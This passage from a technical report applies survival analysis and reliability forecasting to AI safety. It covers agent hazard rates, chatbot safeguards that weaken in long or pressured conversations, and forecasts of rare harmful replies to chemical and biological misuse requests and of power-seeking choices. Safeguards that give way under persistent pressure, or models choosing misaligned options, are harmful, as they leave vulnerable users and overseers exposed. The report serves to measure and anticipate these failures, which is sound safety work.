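The shapes of some hazard curves are uncertain. The researchers had only 15 classified failures for GPT-4o-mini, too few to distinguish a flat hazard from a gently rising one. They list Qwen3 as near-flat in one place and as early-spike in another.

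Telling an agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied its odds of giving in by 8.65, which would raise a hazard of 0.5% to about 4%. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. Part of the spike therefore came from the mix of instructions, much as fragile conversations produce a high hazard on the first turn. An operator who estimated the hazard from one mix of users could be badly wrong about another. Bogdanov and colleagues also warn that their task doesn't represent real deployment.

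### Whether agents have a half-life

The best-known hazard claim about AI comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which proposed that an agent working through a long task has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would take. METR records how long each of its test tasks takes a person, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under Ord's proposal, this horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and an agent that has got through the first hour is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

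If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's report on the data, puts the 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies about three times shorter. A Weibull curve would need a k of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 to match the reported range.

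In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had found a Weibull shape parameter k below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Constant-hazard and Weibull predictions differ most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% success rate on tasks of almost nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies that rate only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Another curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's, so Ord calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain. Safety requirements usually call for at least 99% reliability.

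Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that these curves could not settle the question. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and agents fail the hard ones early, so the hazard can appear to fall in the combined curve even if it doesn't fall within any single task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that, in a standard frailty model, a fitted curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, including a constant or rising hazard.

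Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes are more likely than that. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no reliable sign of a falling hazard remained, and several leading models showed signs of a rising one. The signs of a rising hazard disappeared in the newer of METR's two data releases when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

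The test also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao checked this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Three more experiments, one on a different model, showed the same effect, and longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. We therefore can't infer how the hazard changes within one task from success rates on tasks of different lengths.

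Recording each step can give a better estimate, if the analyst counts only runs that have not yet failed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks and found that a constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal interprets as a rising chance of failure. But those averages seem to include steps after an agent's first mistake, and agents rarely recovered from one, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant.

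*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs, reports that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts as tasks get longer. One of its ten models, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant hazard, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22%. The average for all ten models, however, fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. The evidence doesn't yet justify assuming any one hazard shape for agents in general.

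### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) contains the clearest statement that the hazard may rise for safety measures. It acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

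OpenAI gave no failure rate by conversation length, so its statement indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't provide a hazard to use in a forecast. Its later figures don't provide one either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that newer models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. The improvements show that a hazard measured on one version can be out of date for the next.

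Results from independent studies vary with the setting. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open models gave far fewer safe replies as a simulated user kept pressing them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted 810 simulated mental-health conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a bad stretch. By contrast, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found no significant decline in a purpose-built safety system between shorter conversations and those of 11 to 18 turns.

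The share of safe replies at each turn includes conversations that failed earlier and then recovered. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) measured survival directly, for models that handle both text and images. It scored each reply from −3 to 3, counted a conversation as failed on the first turn with a score below 2, and treated conversations that stayed safe for ten turns as right-censored. In this report's terms, each conversation is a unit and its first score below 2 is the breach.

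### From conversations to a whole deployment

A developer can run thousands of conversations to failure, which very few operators can do with machines. If 10,000 conversations are still at risk on a given turn and the hazard is 0.2%, the standard error of the estimated hazard is under 0.05 percentage points.

But a precise hazard for conversations doesn't tell us when the deployment will breach its threshold. Suppose a company requires that no more than 2% of its chatbot's conversations contain a violation. If conversations last eight turns and the hazard is 0.2% per turn, the share with a violation is 1 − 0.998⁸, or 1.6%, in the first week and in the fiftieth. Data from another million conversations would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't give a breach date, because the share isn't rising toward 2%.

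The deployment would breach its limit if conversations grew to 11 turns, or if an update raised the hazard to 0.26%. The company can calculate both figures in advance from the conversation data and use them as alarm levels. A shift to longer conversations or an update that weakens the safeguards would happen to the deployment as a whole, so to estimate the hazard of either event, the company would have to count deployments or updates as its units rather than conversations. A company that has released 12 updates has 12 such records, however many conversations each version handled.

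## Forecasting with few or no recorded failures

A company whose 12 updates have caused no breaches has no failures from which to estimate the chance that the next update will cause one. A bearing manufacturer with no recorded failures can run a few dozen bearings until they break. An AI developer has fewer options, but it can work out how much the missing failures limit its forecasts and partly replace them with several other kinds of evidence.

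### Why AI models leave so few failure records

Developers usually cut records short by intervening. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. Claude Code had three changes that degraded its quality and three fixes, with no more than 22 days between one and the next. Every fix or rollback ends one record and starts another, so most records are short and right-censored.

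Each new version of a chatbot is also a new design, which may have different weights, instructions and tools, whereas an airline can fly the same type of engine for decades. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, the documents it searches or its tools change, and that engineers then have to retest whatever the change could affect.

Running many copies of a model doesn't solve this, because the copies share the same weights and therefore the same faults. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A standard formula for correlated units gives the number of independent units that would be equally informative:

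effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 10. If one prompt defeats the safeguards in every copy, the correlation is close to 1, and the thousand copies are worth little more than one.

Public incident reports don't make up for the lack of recorded failures either. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database, which held 878 reports of harm or near-harm at the end of 2024. An earlier analysis of 126 incidents found 72 that concerned reliability, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. Zheng and colleagues warn that nobody can turn such counts into probabilities, because the number of systems in use is unknown and some incidents may go unreported.

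Zheng and colleagues also blame the shortage of data on companies that keep their data private, universities that lack test facilities, and developers who put accuracy and speed ahead of reliability. To help, they set up DR-AIR, a free public repository of incident reports, Californian records of self-driving car disengagements and collisions, and results from tests of classifiers and simulated driving systems. It had no degradation data, and they had not yet seen any for AI. AgingBench has since produced some for agents with memory, though from simulated sessions.

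### How many complete records a forecast needs

Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, asked how many run-to-failure records a method must learn from before its forecasts become dependable. They treat each record as a single observation, however many readings it contains, because readings from the same unit are not independent. They show that, in the worst case, no learning method can make its mean squared error shrink faster than

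p/n,

where n is the number of complete records and p measures the complexity of the forecasting model, roughly how many different patterns it could fit. The error itself therefore shrinks in proportion to √(p/n), and halving it takes four times as many records.

For planning, Le and Nguyen turn this into a rule of thumb:

typical error = 0.126 × B × √(p/n),

where B is the longest remaining life that the model can predict. They chose the constant 0.126 to fit the performance of a neural network on simulated jet engines.

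Suppose a company has followed five earlier chatbots until each breached its threshold, and wants to forecast up to 52 weeks ahead. For a neural network like the one tested on the engines, p is 320, and the rule gives an error of about 52 weeks, the whole forecasting range. For a very simple model with p = 4, the rule gives an error of about 6 weeks. The simple model might still be wrong for other reasons, such as fitting a straight line to a curved decline.

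The rule predicts errors 1.7 to 7.8 times as large as those in published tests on engines, bearings and batteries. Since the required number of records grows with the square of that ratio, the rule could overstate this number by a factor of 3 to 60. It is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for deciding exactly how many failures to collect. For one planned battery study, the rule gives a requirement of about 2,030 complete records with a neural network, but only 57 if the model already includes how batteries fade.

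### What a fleet of 124 batteries makes possible

The battery dataset from Severson and colleagues (2019) is a good example of an adequate supply of failures. According to Le and Nguyen, it covers 124 lithium-ion cells that lasted from 150 to 2,300 charging cycles. A fairly simple statistical model used each cell's first 100 cycles, about 12% of the average life, to predict the lifetimes of cells outside its training data, with an average error of 9.1%.

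Le and Nguyen refitted the model on smaller random samples. The error was about 19% with 20 cells, 12% with 60 and 9.8% with 100. Under the square-root rule, five times as many cells would reduce an error of 19% to 8.5%, close to the 9.8% they found. The improvement is therefore consistent with the predicted rate for unsquared errors. Le and Nguyen describe it as slower than their theory predicts, but they compare it with the rate for squared errors.

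They also count all 124 cells as training records, although Severson and colleagues held some back for testing. The 9.1% error therefore came from fewer than 124 failures, which is encouraging for anyone with a small fleet. But most AI developers have far fewer than 20 complete records from comparable deployments, and using 20 cells gave twice the error of using 100.

Adding records can't remove the differences between units. Le and Nguyen estimate the error that remains, even with unlimited records, as

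standard deviation of the lifetimes / √3.

If chatbots take an average of 20 weeks to breach a threshold, with a standard deviation of 9 weeks, this limit is about 5 weeks. For the batteries, whose lifetimes have a standard deviation of 370 cycles, the limit is 214 cycles, or 27% of the average life.

But the error in Severson and colleagues' forecasts was only about 73 cycles, a third of the supposed minimum. Le and Nguyen explain that the limit applies to methods that don't adapt to the individual unit, whereas a cell's first 100 cycles reveal much about how it will age. Careful measurement of the current deployment can therefore reduce error that would remain even with more data on past deployments.

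### What an unfinished record is worth

Most AI records stop before a breach, so their value depends on how much forecasters can learn about the end of a record from an early part of it. Le and Nguyen calculate this for damage that grows in proportion to τ^β, where τ is the fraction of the unit's life that has passed. Damage grows linearly if β is 1, but if β is 3, as they assume for bearings, most of it occurs late in life.

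A record that covers the first fraction c of a unit's life contains a share c^(2β−1) of the information that a complete record gives about the unit's condition. Its share of the information about the failure date is smaller, c^(2β+1). These are the shares for a record that stops halfway:

| How damage grows | Share of the information about condition | Share of the information about the failure date |
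|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 50% | 12.5% |
| Mostly late, as in bearings (β = 3) | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Mostly early, as Le and Nguyen assume for batteries | 99% | 69% |

Le and Nguyen emphasise the first measure, by which 32 half-finished bearing records are equivalent to one complete record. The second measure is more relevant to forecasting a failure date, and by that measure 128 are needed. An AI model that works well for a year and then breaks down, as one of Vela and colleagues' neural networks did, would presumably resemble the bearing. A developer who replaces every model after six months could collect many half-finished records and learn very little about the breakdown.

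The reason a record stopped also matters, because survival methods normally assume that the units that drop out were as likely to fail soon as those that stayed. Suppose ten chatbots are still within their safety thresholds after six months. The company retires four because their scores are falling, and one of the other six breaches its threshold in the seventh month. Treating the four as ordinary right-censored records gives a hazard of 1/6, or 17%. If all four would have breached that month, the true hazard was 5/10, or 50%. Retiring declining models early can therefore make a type of model look safer than it would be if they were left running. Companies should record why they retired each model, so that an analyst can at least see how much the forecast depends on this assumption.

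### Learning from fragments

A method can learn from fragments even when nobody knows which unit they came from. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, make use of a simple relationship. As long as a unit survives the current cycle,

expected remaining life now = 1 + expected remaining life at the next cycle.

If the method predicts that a unit in its current condition has 40 cycles left, it learns to predict 41 for the unit's condition one cycle earlier. Repeating this step passes information back from the few fragments that end in failure to the many that don't.

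Yan and colleagues tested the method on the simulated C-MAPSS jet engines. They cut the records into short fragments and removed the engines' identities and ages. With 10% of the fragments, the average error was between 23% and 26% of an engine's life across the four subsets. The same neural network, trained in the ordinary way on only those fragments that reached failure, had errors of 41% to 65%. With the complete records, the new method's errors were 20% to 22%, so losing most of the data had little effect. Yan and colleagues chose the settings for every method by its error on the test engines, so all these errors would probably be somewhat higher in practice.

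The approach might suit a chatbot company that keeps only anonymous excerpts of conversations. But it needs some excerpts that end in a failure, because without them, adding 100 cycles to every prediction would satisfy the equation just as well. Yan and colleagues also say that their test does not cover records that stopped for a reason related to the unit's condition, as with the four retired chatbots.

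Missing measurements are a smaller problem than missing failures. In *Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data*, Cheng, Pang and Hu (2025) estimate remaining life from each reading separately, then fit a single curve through the estimates, so they don't need to guess the readings in between. They randomly removed 50% to 90% of the readings from the C-MAPSS training engines but kept each engine's known lifetime.

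With half the readings missing from the training engines, the error was 17 to 19 cycles across the four subsets. With 90% missing, it was 16 to 20. The error rose more when the engines being forecast also had gaps in their records. On one subset, it was 19 cycles with half the readings missing from both the training and the test engines, and 26 with 90% missing. An operator with a limited budget for safety audits might therefore do better to audit old deployments less often, but follow them to the end, and save the frequent audits for the current one.

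### When nothing has failed

If a system has passed n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a clean run of that length would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred trials without a violation are enough to show that the violation rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. A service with ten million requests a day could pass the three-million-trial test and still have up to ten failures a day.

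The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running the same 1,000 prompts 3,000 times gives three million results but leaves out every kind of request those prompts don't cover. If an automated grader misses half of all violations, the upper limit doubles.

The same calculation applies to updates, of which there are far fewer. Twelve updates without a breach give a 95% upper limit of 22% on the chance of a breach per update (the approximation 3/n gives 25%, because it is less accurate for small n). If the chance were 22%, there would be a 95% probability of at least one breach in the next 12 updates. The same holds for any n, so a record without failures can never rule out, at 95% confidence, that a failure is very likely within the next period of the same length.

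The upper limit isn't a best estimate. After 12 clean updates, an analyst who began by treating every chance of a breach from 0% to 100% as equally likely would estimate a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, that the next update causes one. Someone who began with good reasons to trust the company's testing would estimate a lower chance.

### Extrapolating from the requests that came closest

A clean test can reveal more if the tester measures how close each request came to causing a failure. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests. Asked many more times, it might comply with one of them once in a thousand attempts and with another once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures in much larger numbers of requests. Their method has four steps:

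1. Estimate each request's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.2, 1 in 100 has −1.5, and 1 in 2 has 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of all test requests that score at least as high, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
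4. Extend the line to scores so high that only one request in n would reach them, where n is the number of requests expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values approach a Gumbel distribution as the sample grows, and its upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in language models, but their main evidence is that the forecasts worked reasonably well.

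If Q(n) is the score that one request in n reaches, then S = 1/n at that score. The equation of the line becomes −log n = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The elicitation probability at that score is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The paper prints log n − b, which does not follow from the preceding equation and is apparently a sign error for log n + b.

Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives a = −4.5 and b = −15.6. The forecasts are:

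| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 23% |

With the printed sign, the formula would give 99% for the first row, for a test in which the model refused everything.

An operator can convert these numbers to days. Suppose the company will not accept a 10% chance of success for any request. The fitted line reaches 10% at about 140,000 requests. If users send 10,000 such requests a day, the forecast date is day 14, or day 7 if traffic doubles.

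Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on 19 topics. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each topic. In most tests, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

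The table shows the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| What the method forecast | Top-ten line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous reply, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
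| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The second row is the most relevant to a forecast date, because it covers the number of requests until one exceeds a set probability. An error of 0.8 orders of magnitude is a factor of about six, so a breach forecast for day 14 could easily come on day 2 or day 84.

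The method forecast the highest elicitation probability to within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. The average error implies that the other forecasts missed by more than a factor of 100 on average, although the probabilities involved were usually tiny. The method underestimated the risk, which is the less safe error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and checking many replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

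All these forecasts assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. This is a strong assumption for misuse, because people who fail to get an answer try something else. If a better way of phrasing harmful requests spreads on day 10, a line fitted to earlier requests no longer gives a useful forecast for day 14. Forecasts for deployment would also have to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues did in their experiments, where the largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000. They write that deployed models handle billions of requests a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test requests would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million or more.

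Unlike a worn bearing, the model in the example is no worse on day 14 than on day 1. A rare failure has had more chances to appear because more people have used the model. As with any constant hazard, replacing the model with a fresh copy wouldn't help, and the overall violation rate wouldn't move towards a limit such as 3%. The method therefore suits failures so serious that a single one would count as a breach.

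Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. They did not test this, but it would be close to a remaining-useful-life forecast measured in requests. Refitting the line every week would also help show whether requests or the model had changed.

### Making failures happen sooner

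Manufacturers often can't wait for failures either, so they test products under harsher conditions than those of normal use. Zheng and colleagues give the basic relationship:

life in normal use = A × life under stress,

where A is the acceleration factor. The chance of failing by day 100 in normal use is then the same as the chance of failing by day 100/A in the test. For heat, the Arrhenius equation relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature. With a typical value for the energy the reaction needs (0.7 electronvolts), a component ages about eight times as fast at 85 °C as at 55 °C.

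For an AI system, the simplest approach is to increase the rate of use. If an agent normally has five sessions a day and a tester runs 500, the acceleration factor is 100, and a breach after two days of testing corresponds to one after 200 days of service. This works if the failure depends only on the number of sessions, as when memory fills with similar entries. It won't reproduce a decline caused by changes in the world, because those changes happen at their usual pace during the test.

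A tester can also make the inputs harder. For one DR-AIR dataset, researchers attacked an image classifier with deliberately altered pictures, retrained it on those pictures, and repeated the process, for example over 30 rounds. Its accuracy fell at first and then recovered. Retraining changed the classifier during the test, so the results describe how well it adapted more than how long the original version would have lasted.

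Harder inputs also make the acceleration factor easy to misjudge. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's messages are hostile, and a tester raises this to 50%. Suppose also that the hazard is 2% per hostile message and 0.01% per ordinary one. The overall hazard is then about 0.03% per message in service and 1.0% in the test, so the acceleration factor is about 34. A tester who assumed that only hostile messages cause failures would use a factor of 50 and predict an average life of about 5,000 messages, when the true figure is about 3,300. The tester could avoid this mistake by estimating the two hazards separately and weighting them by the shares of hostile and ordinary messages in real use.

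The third approach changes the environment. For another DR-AIR dataset, researchers simulated driving in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, and inserted errors into the object-detection software. They recorded how these errors spread to the software that locates the objects. A model that accounted for this spread predicted failures better than models that treated each part separately. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest similar tests with broken tools, changed data formats, corrupted memory and hostile instructions hidden in documents.

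Zheng and colleagues give no acceleration factor for any of these datasets, and no known law relates the hostility of a prompt to a failure rate as the Arrhenius equation relates temperature to ageing. Accelerated tests can show which faults a system has and whether its safeguards catch them. To forecast a breach date from the results, a developer would also need failure counts from ordinary use. Most recent tests of agents use simulated tasks or faults that researchers inserted, and Pan and colleagues say that field records must confirm the results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates.

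## Combining a model of the cause with the data

The Arrhenius equation lets a manufacturer convert hours in an oven into years of service because it describes how heat speeds up a chemical reaction. Knowing the cause of failure can also improve the forecast for a single machine and reduce the number of past failures needed to make it. Salinas-Camus and colleagues divide models into physics-based models, which describe how damage develops, data-driven models, which learn from sensor records, and hybrids of the two. Physics-based models are hard to validate and usually cover one component instead of a whole system. Cofre-Martel, Lopez Droguett and Modarres (2020), in *Uncovering the Underlying Physics of Degrading System Behavior*, add that so few suitable equations exist that studies mostly deal with corrosion and local crack growth.

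### How a crack grows

Engineers predict the growth of fatigue cracks with Paris' law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m.

Here a is the crack's length, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants of the material. ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies in each cycle. For a small crack in a wide plate, ΔK is roughly Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the range of the stress on the plate. A longer crack therefore grows faster under the same load.

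If m is 3, integrating the law gives the number of cycles until the crack reaches a critical length L:

remaining cycles = 2 / (C(Δσ√π)³) × (1/√a − 1/√L).

Suppose Δσ is 100 megapascals, C is 10⁻¹¹ (with lengths in metres), and the part fails when the crack reaches 16 mm. A 1 mm crack then has about 850,000 cycles left, and takes two-thirds of them to grow to 4 mm. An engineer who assumed the crack would keep growing at its initial rate would predict ten times the true life.

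The law also predicts crack growth under loads the part has not yet carried, which a curve fitted only to past crack lengths can't do. For example, increasing the stress range by 10% multiplies the growth rate by 1.1³, or about 1.33, and shortens the life by about a quarter.

### Updating the law with a particle filter

In practice, C varies between specimens and crack measurements contain errors. A particle filter handles both problems by tracking many possible versions of the crack at once:

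1. Draw a set of candidates, or particles, each with a possible crack length and a possible value of C.
2. Use Paris' law to predict each candidate's length at the next inspection, with some random variation.
3. Measure the crack, and weight each candidate by how probable that measurement would be if the candidate were correct.
4. Draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that likely candidates appear several times and unlikely ones mostly disappear. Change the copies slightly to keep them from becoming identical.
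5. Run every candidate forward to the threshold. The spread of their arrival times is the forecast.

The filter repeats these steps at every inspection. A small example uses five candidates, all with a 4 mm crack. After 100,000 cycles, an inspection finds a crack of 6.4 mm, with a typical measurement error of 0.5 mm:

| Candidate value of C (× 10⁻¹¹) | Predicted length | Weight after the inspection | Cycles left |
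|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.0 mm | 1% | 373,000 |
| 0.8 | 5.4 mm | 7% | 255,000 |
| 1.0 | 5.9 mm | 27% | 184,000 |
| 1.2 | 6.4 mm | 45% | 137,000 |
| 1.4 | 7.0 mm | 20% | 103,000 |

With equal weights, the average forecast would be 210,000 cycles. The inspection reduces it to 153,000. A real filter uses hundreds or thousands of candidates.

Particle filters don't need run-to-failure records, as Salinas-Camus and colleagues point out, but they need a function that describes how damage develops. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of hybrid methods, describes a filter by Li (2024) that takes this function from Paris' law. Without such a law, engineers have to learn the function from data.

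### Giving a neural network the inferred state of health

Jet engine designers have performance models that calculate temperatures, pressures and speeds from the flight conditions and the efficiency of each part, but no single equation describes how a whole engine wears out. *Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) used a performance model to infer the engine's health and a neural network to make the forecast.

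Their model has three adjustable health parameters, such as the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine, which no sensor measures directly. At each reading, the method assumes

health now = health before + random change,

sensor readings = F(flight conditions, health now) + noise,

where F is the performance model. An unscented Kalman filter, which tracks an average and a spread instead of many separate candidates, adjusts the health parameters until the model's output agrees with the sensors. The neural network then receives the 20 original inputs and 30 more from the adjusted model, including the health parameters. It learns from past failures how these inputs relate to remaining life.

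The researchers simulated nine engines under flight conditions recorded on commercial jets. They trained the network on six engines and tested it on three, two of which flew shorter and lower routes than the training engines. They measured the prediction horizon, which is how many cycles before failure the error comes within five cycles and stays there. With a convolutional network, the extra inputs lengthened the average horizon from 16 cycles to 37. The typical error over an engine's life fell by 16%, from 4.95 to 4.14 cycles, and by 12% and 47% for two other types of network.

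The health parameters accounted for more than half of the reduction in the convolutional network's error. When Arias Chao and colleagues distorted the estimated loss of health by 50% in either direction, the error rose to about 4.7 cycles, but this was still slightly lower than the error of the network without physics.

The hybrid also seemed to need fewer examples of failure for training. With three training engines instead of six, its error rose by 2%, while the data-only network's rose from 4.95 to 5.97 cycles, or 21%. (The paper gives 17%, apparently because it divides by the larger error.) But the three engines left out had a simpler fault than the test engines, so they were the least relevant examples. Leaving out three engines with the same fault as the test engines might have increased both networks' errors more.

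The simulation also favoured the hybrid, because the performance model approximated the simulator that produced the data. Real engines can deviate from their models in ways that nobody has described. *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction based on Physics-aware Hybrid Framework* reports errors 29–48% lower than those of earlier hybrids in an evaluation that included 12 years of records from 53 F100 engines. That comparison with other hybrids doesn't show how much physics adds to data alone. The 2026 review also describes a hybrid for ship motors that its developers tested on one case and never compared numerically with other forecasting methods.

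Cofre-Martel and colleagues penalised a neural network whenever its forecasts broke a differential equation. Instead of using a known law, they had a second network learn the equation from the same data. On the simplest set of simulated C-MAPSS engines, the error was 17.8 cycles, and they acknowledge that more complex networks do better. An equation learned this way can make forecasts smoother and easier to interpret, but it adds no outside knowledge of the cause.

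### What a correct law saves and a wrong law costs

When the correct degradation law is known, the model only has to estimate the law's parameters and a simple correction. This reduces p, the measure of model complexity in Le and Nguyen's rule of thumb, and the number of failure records needed falls in proportion. For a small recurrent network on the C-MAPSS engines, p falls from 320 to 23, and the predicted number of engines needed falls by 93%, from 198 to 14.

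This saving comes from using a simpler model. A plain linear model of the same engines already has a p of 22, so adding the law to it would save nothing. The law is valuable because it makes a simple model accurate, whereas a linear model may be inaccurate. Nobody has confirmed the 93% figure by training on 14 engines. The published hybrids that Le and Nguyen cite were about as accurate as ordinary deep networks, which is consistent with the prediction but doesn't test it.

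If the assumed law is wrong, the squared error has two parts:

squared error ≈ Δ + (a term proportional to p/n),

where n is the number of records. The second part shrinks as records accumulate, but Δ, the squared gap between the true law and the best version of the assumed one, does not. In Le and Nguyen's example, bearing damage grows with the cube of the fraction of life used. A forecaster who assumes a straight line has a permanent error of about 28% of the average life.

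Applying their formula to different numbers of bearings gives these errors, as a share of the average life:

| Forecasting model | 6 bearings | 100 bearings | 1,000 bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with no assumed law | 93% | 23% | 7% |
| Straight line (wrong) | 32% | 28% | 28% |
| Cubic growth (correct) | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The formula tends to overstate errors, especially for neural networks, so the order matters more than the exact figures. With six bearings, even the wrong law gives smaller errors than the network, and Le and Nguyen expect that simple but wrong models can be more accurate when there are fewer than about 20 records. Most AI developers have fewer than that. But a developer who adopts a convenient law for this reason should be ready to drop it as records accumulate.

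A wrong degradation law does little harm if its curve can still fit roughly the right shape. For the same bearings, an exponential curve that can bend either way has a permanent error of only about 3%. However, the theory assumes that one kind of damage operates throughout a unit's life and that new units come from the same population as old ones.

### What could replace physics for an AI model

No known law relates a language model's safety to its time in service. Some parts of an AI system do work in ways that imply a law, however, and an agent's memory is the clearest example. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes after every session, and each rewrite keeps any given fact with probability q. If the losses are independent, then

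share of facts left after k rewrites = q^k.

With q = 0.98, 70.9% of the original facts remain after 17 rewrites and 69.5% after 18. An operator who requires 70% should therefore expect a breach at the 18th rewrite. The operator can make this forecast before the agent has lost any facts, if 0.98 is a reasonable estimate from earlier tests.

Measurements can then correct the estimate. Suppose the operator plants 200 facts and finds that 195, 190, 185, 181 and 176 remain after the first five rewrites. The agent has lost 24 facts in 951 chances to lose one (200 in the first rewrite, 195 in the second, and so on), which gives a q of 0.975 and a predicted breach at the 14th rewrite. If the original q of 0.98 came from a similar agent that lost 20 facts in 1,000 chances, the combined data show 44 losses in 1,951 chances, which gives a q of 0.977 and a predicted breach at the 16th rewrite. With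 data from the five rewrites alone, the predicted breach has a wide range, from about the 10th rewrite to the 24th.

The forecast depends on how the memory works, and leaving a small detail out of the model can make it badly wrong. AgingBench found that some memory systems lose most facts when they first write them down. If an agent records only 80% of facts and then keeps 98% at each rewrite, retention falls below 70% at the seventh rewrite. If it had recorded every fact, that would happen at the 18th.

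Retention follows a different law when the notes have a strict size limit. Suppose they have room for 100 facts, each session adds ten, and nothing is lost until they are full. Retention stays at 100% for ten sessions and then equals 100 divided by the total number of facts added so far. It falls below 70% in session 15. An operator who assumed a constant q would see no losses in the first ten sessions and predict that retention would never fall below 70%.

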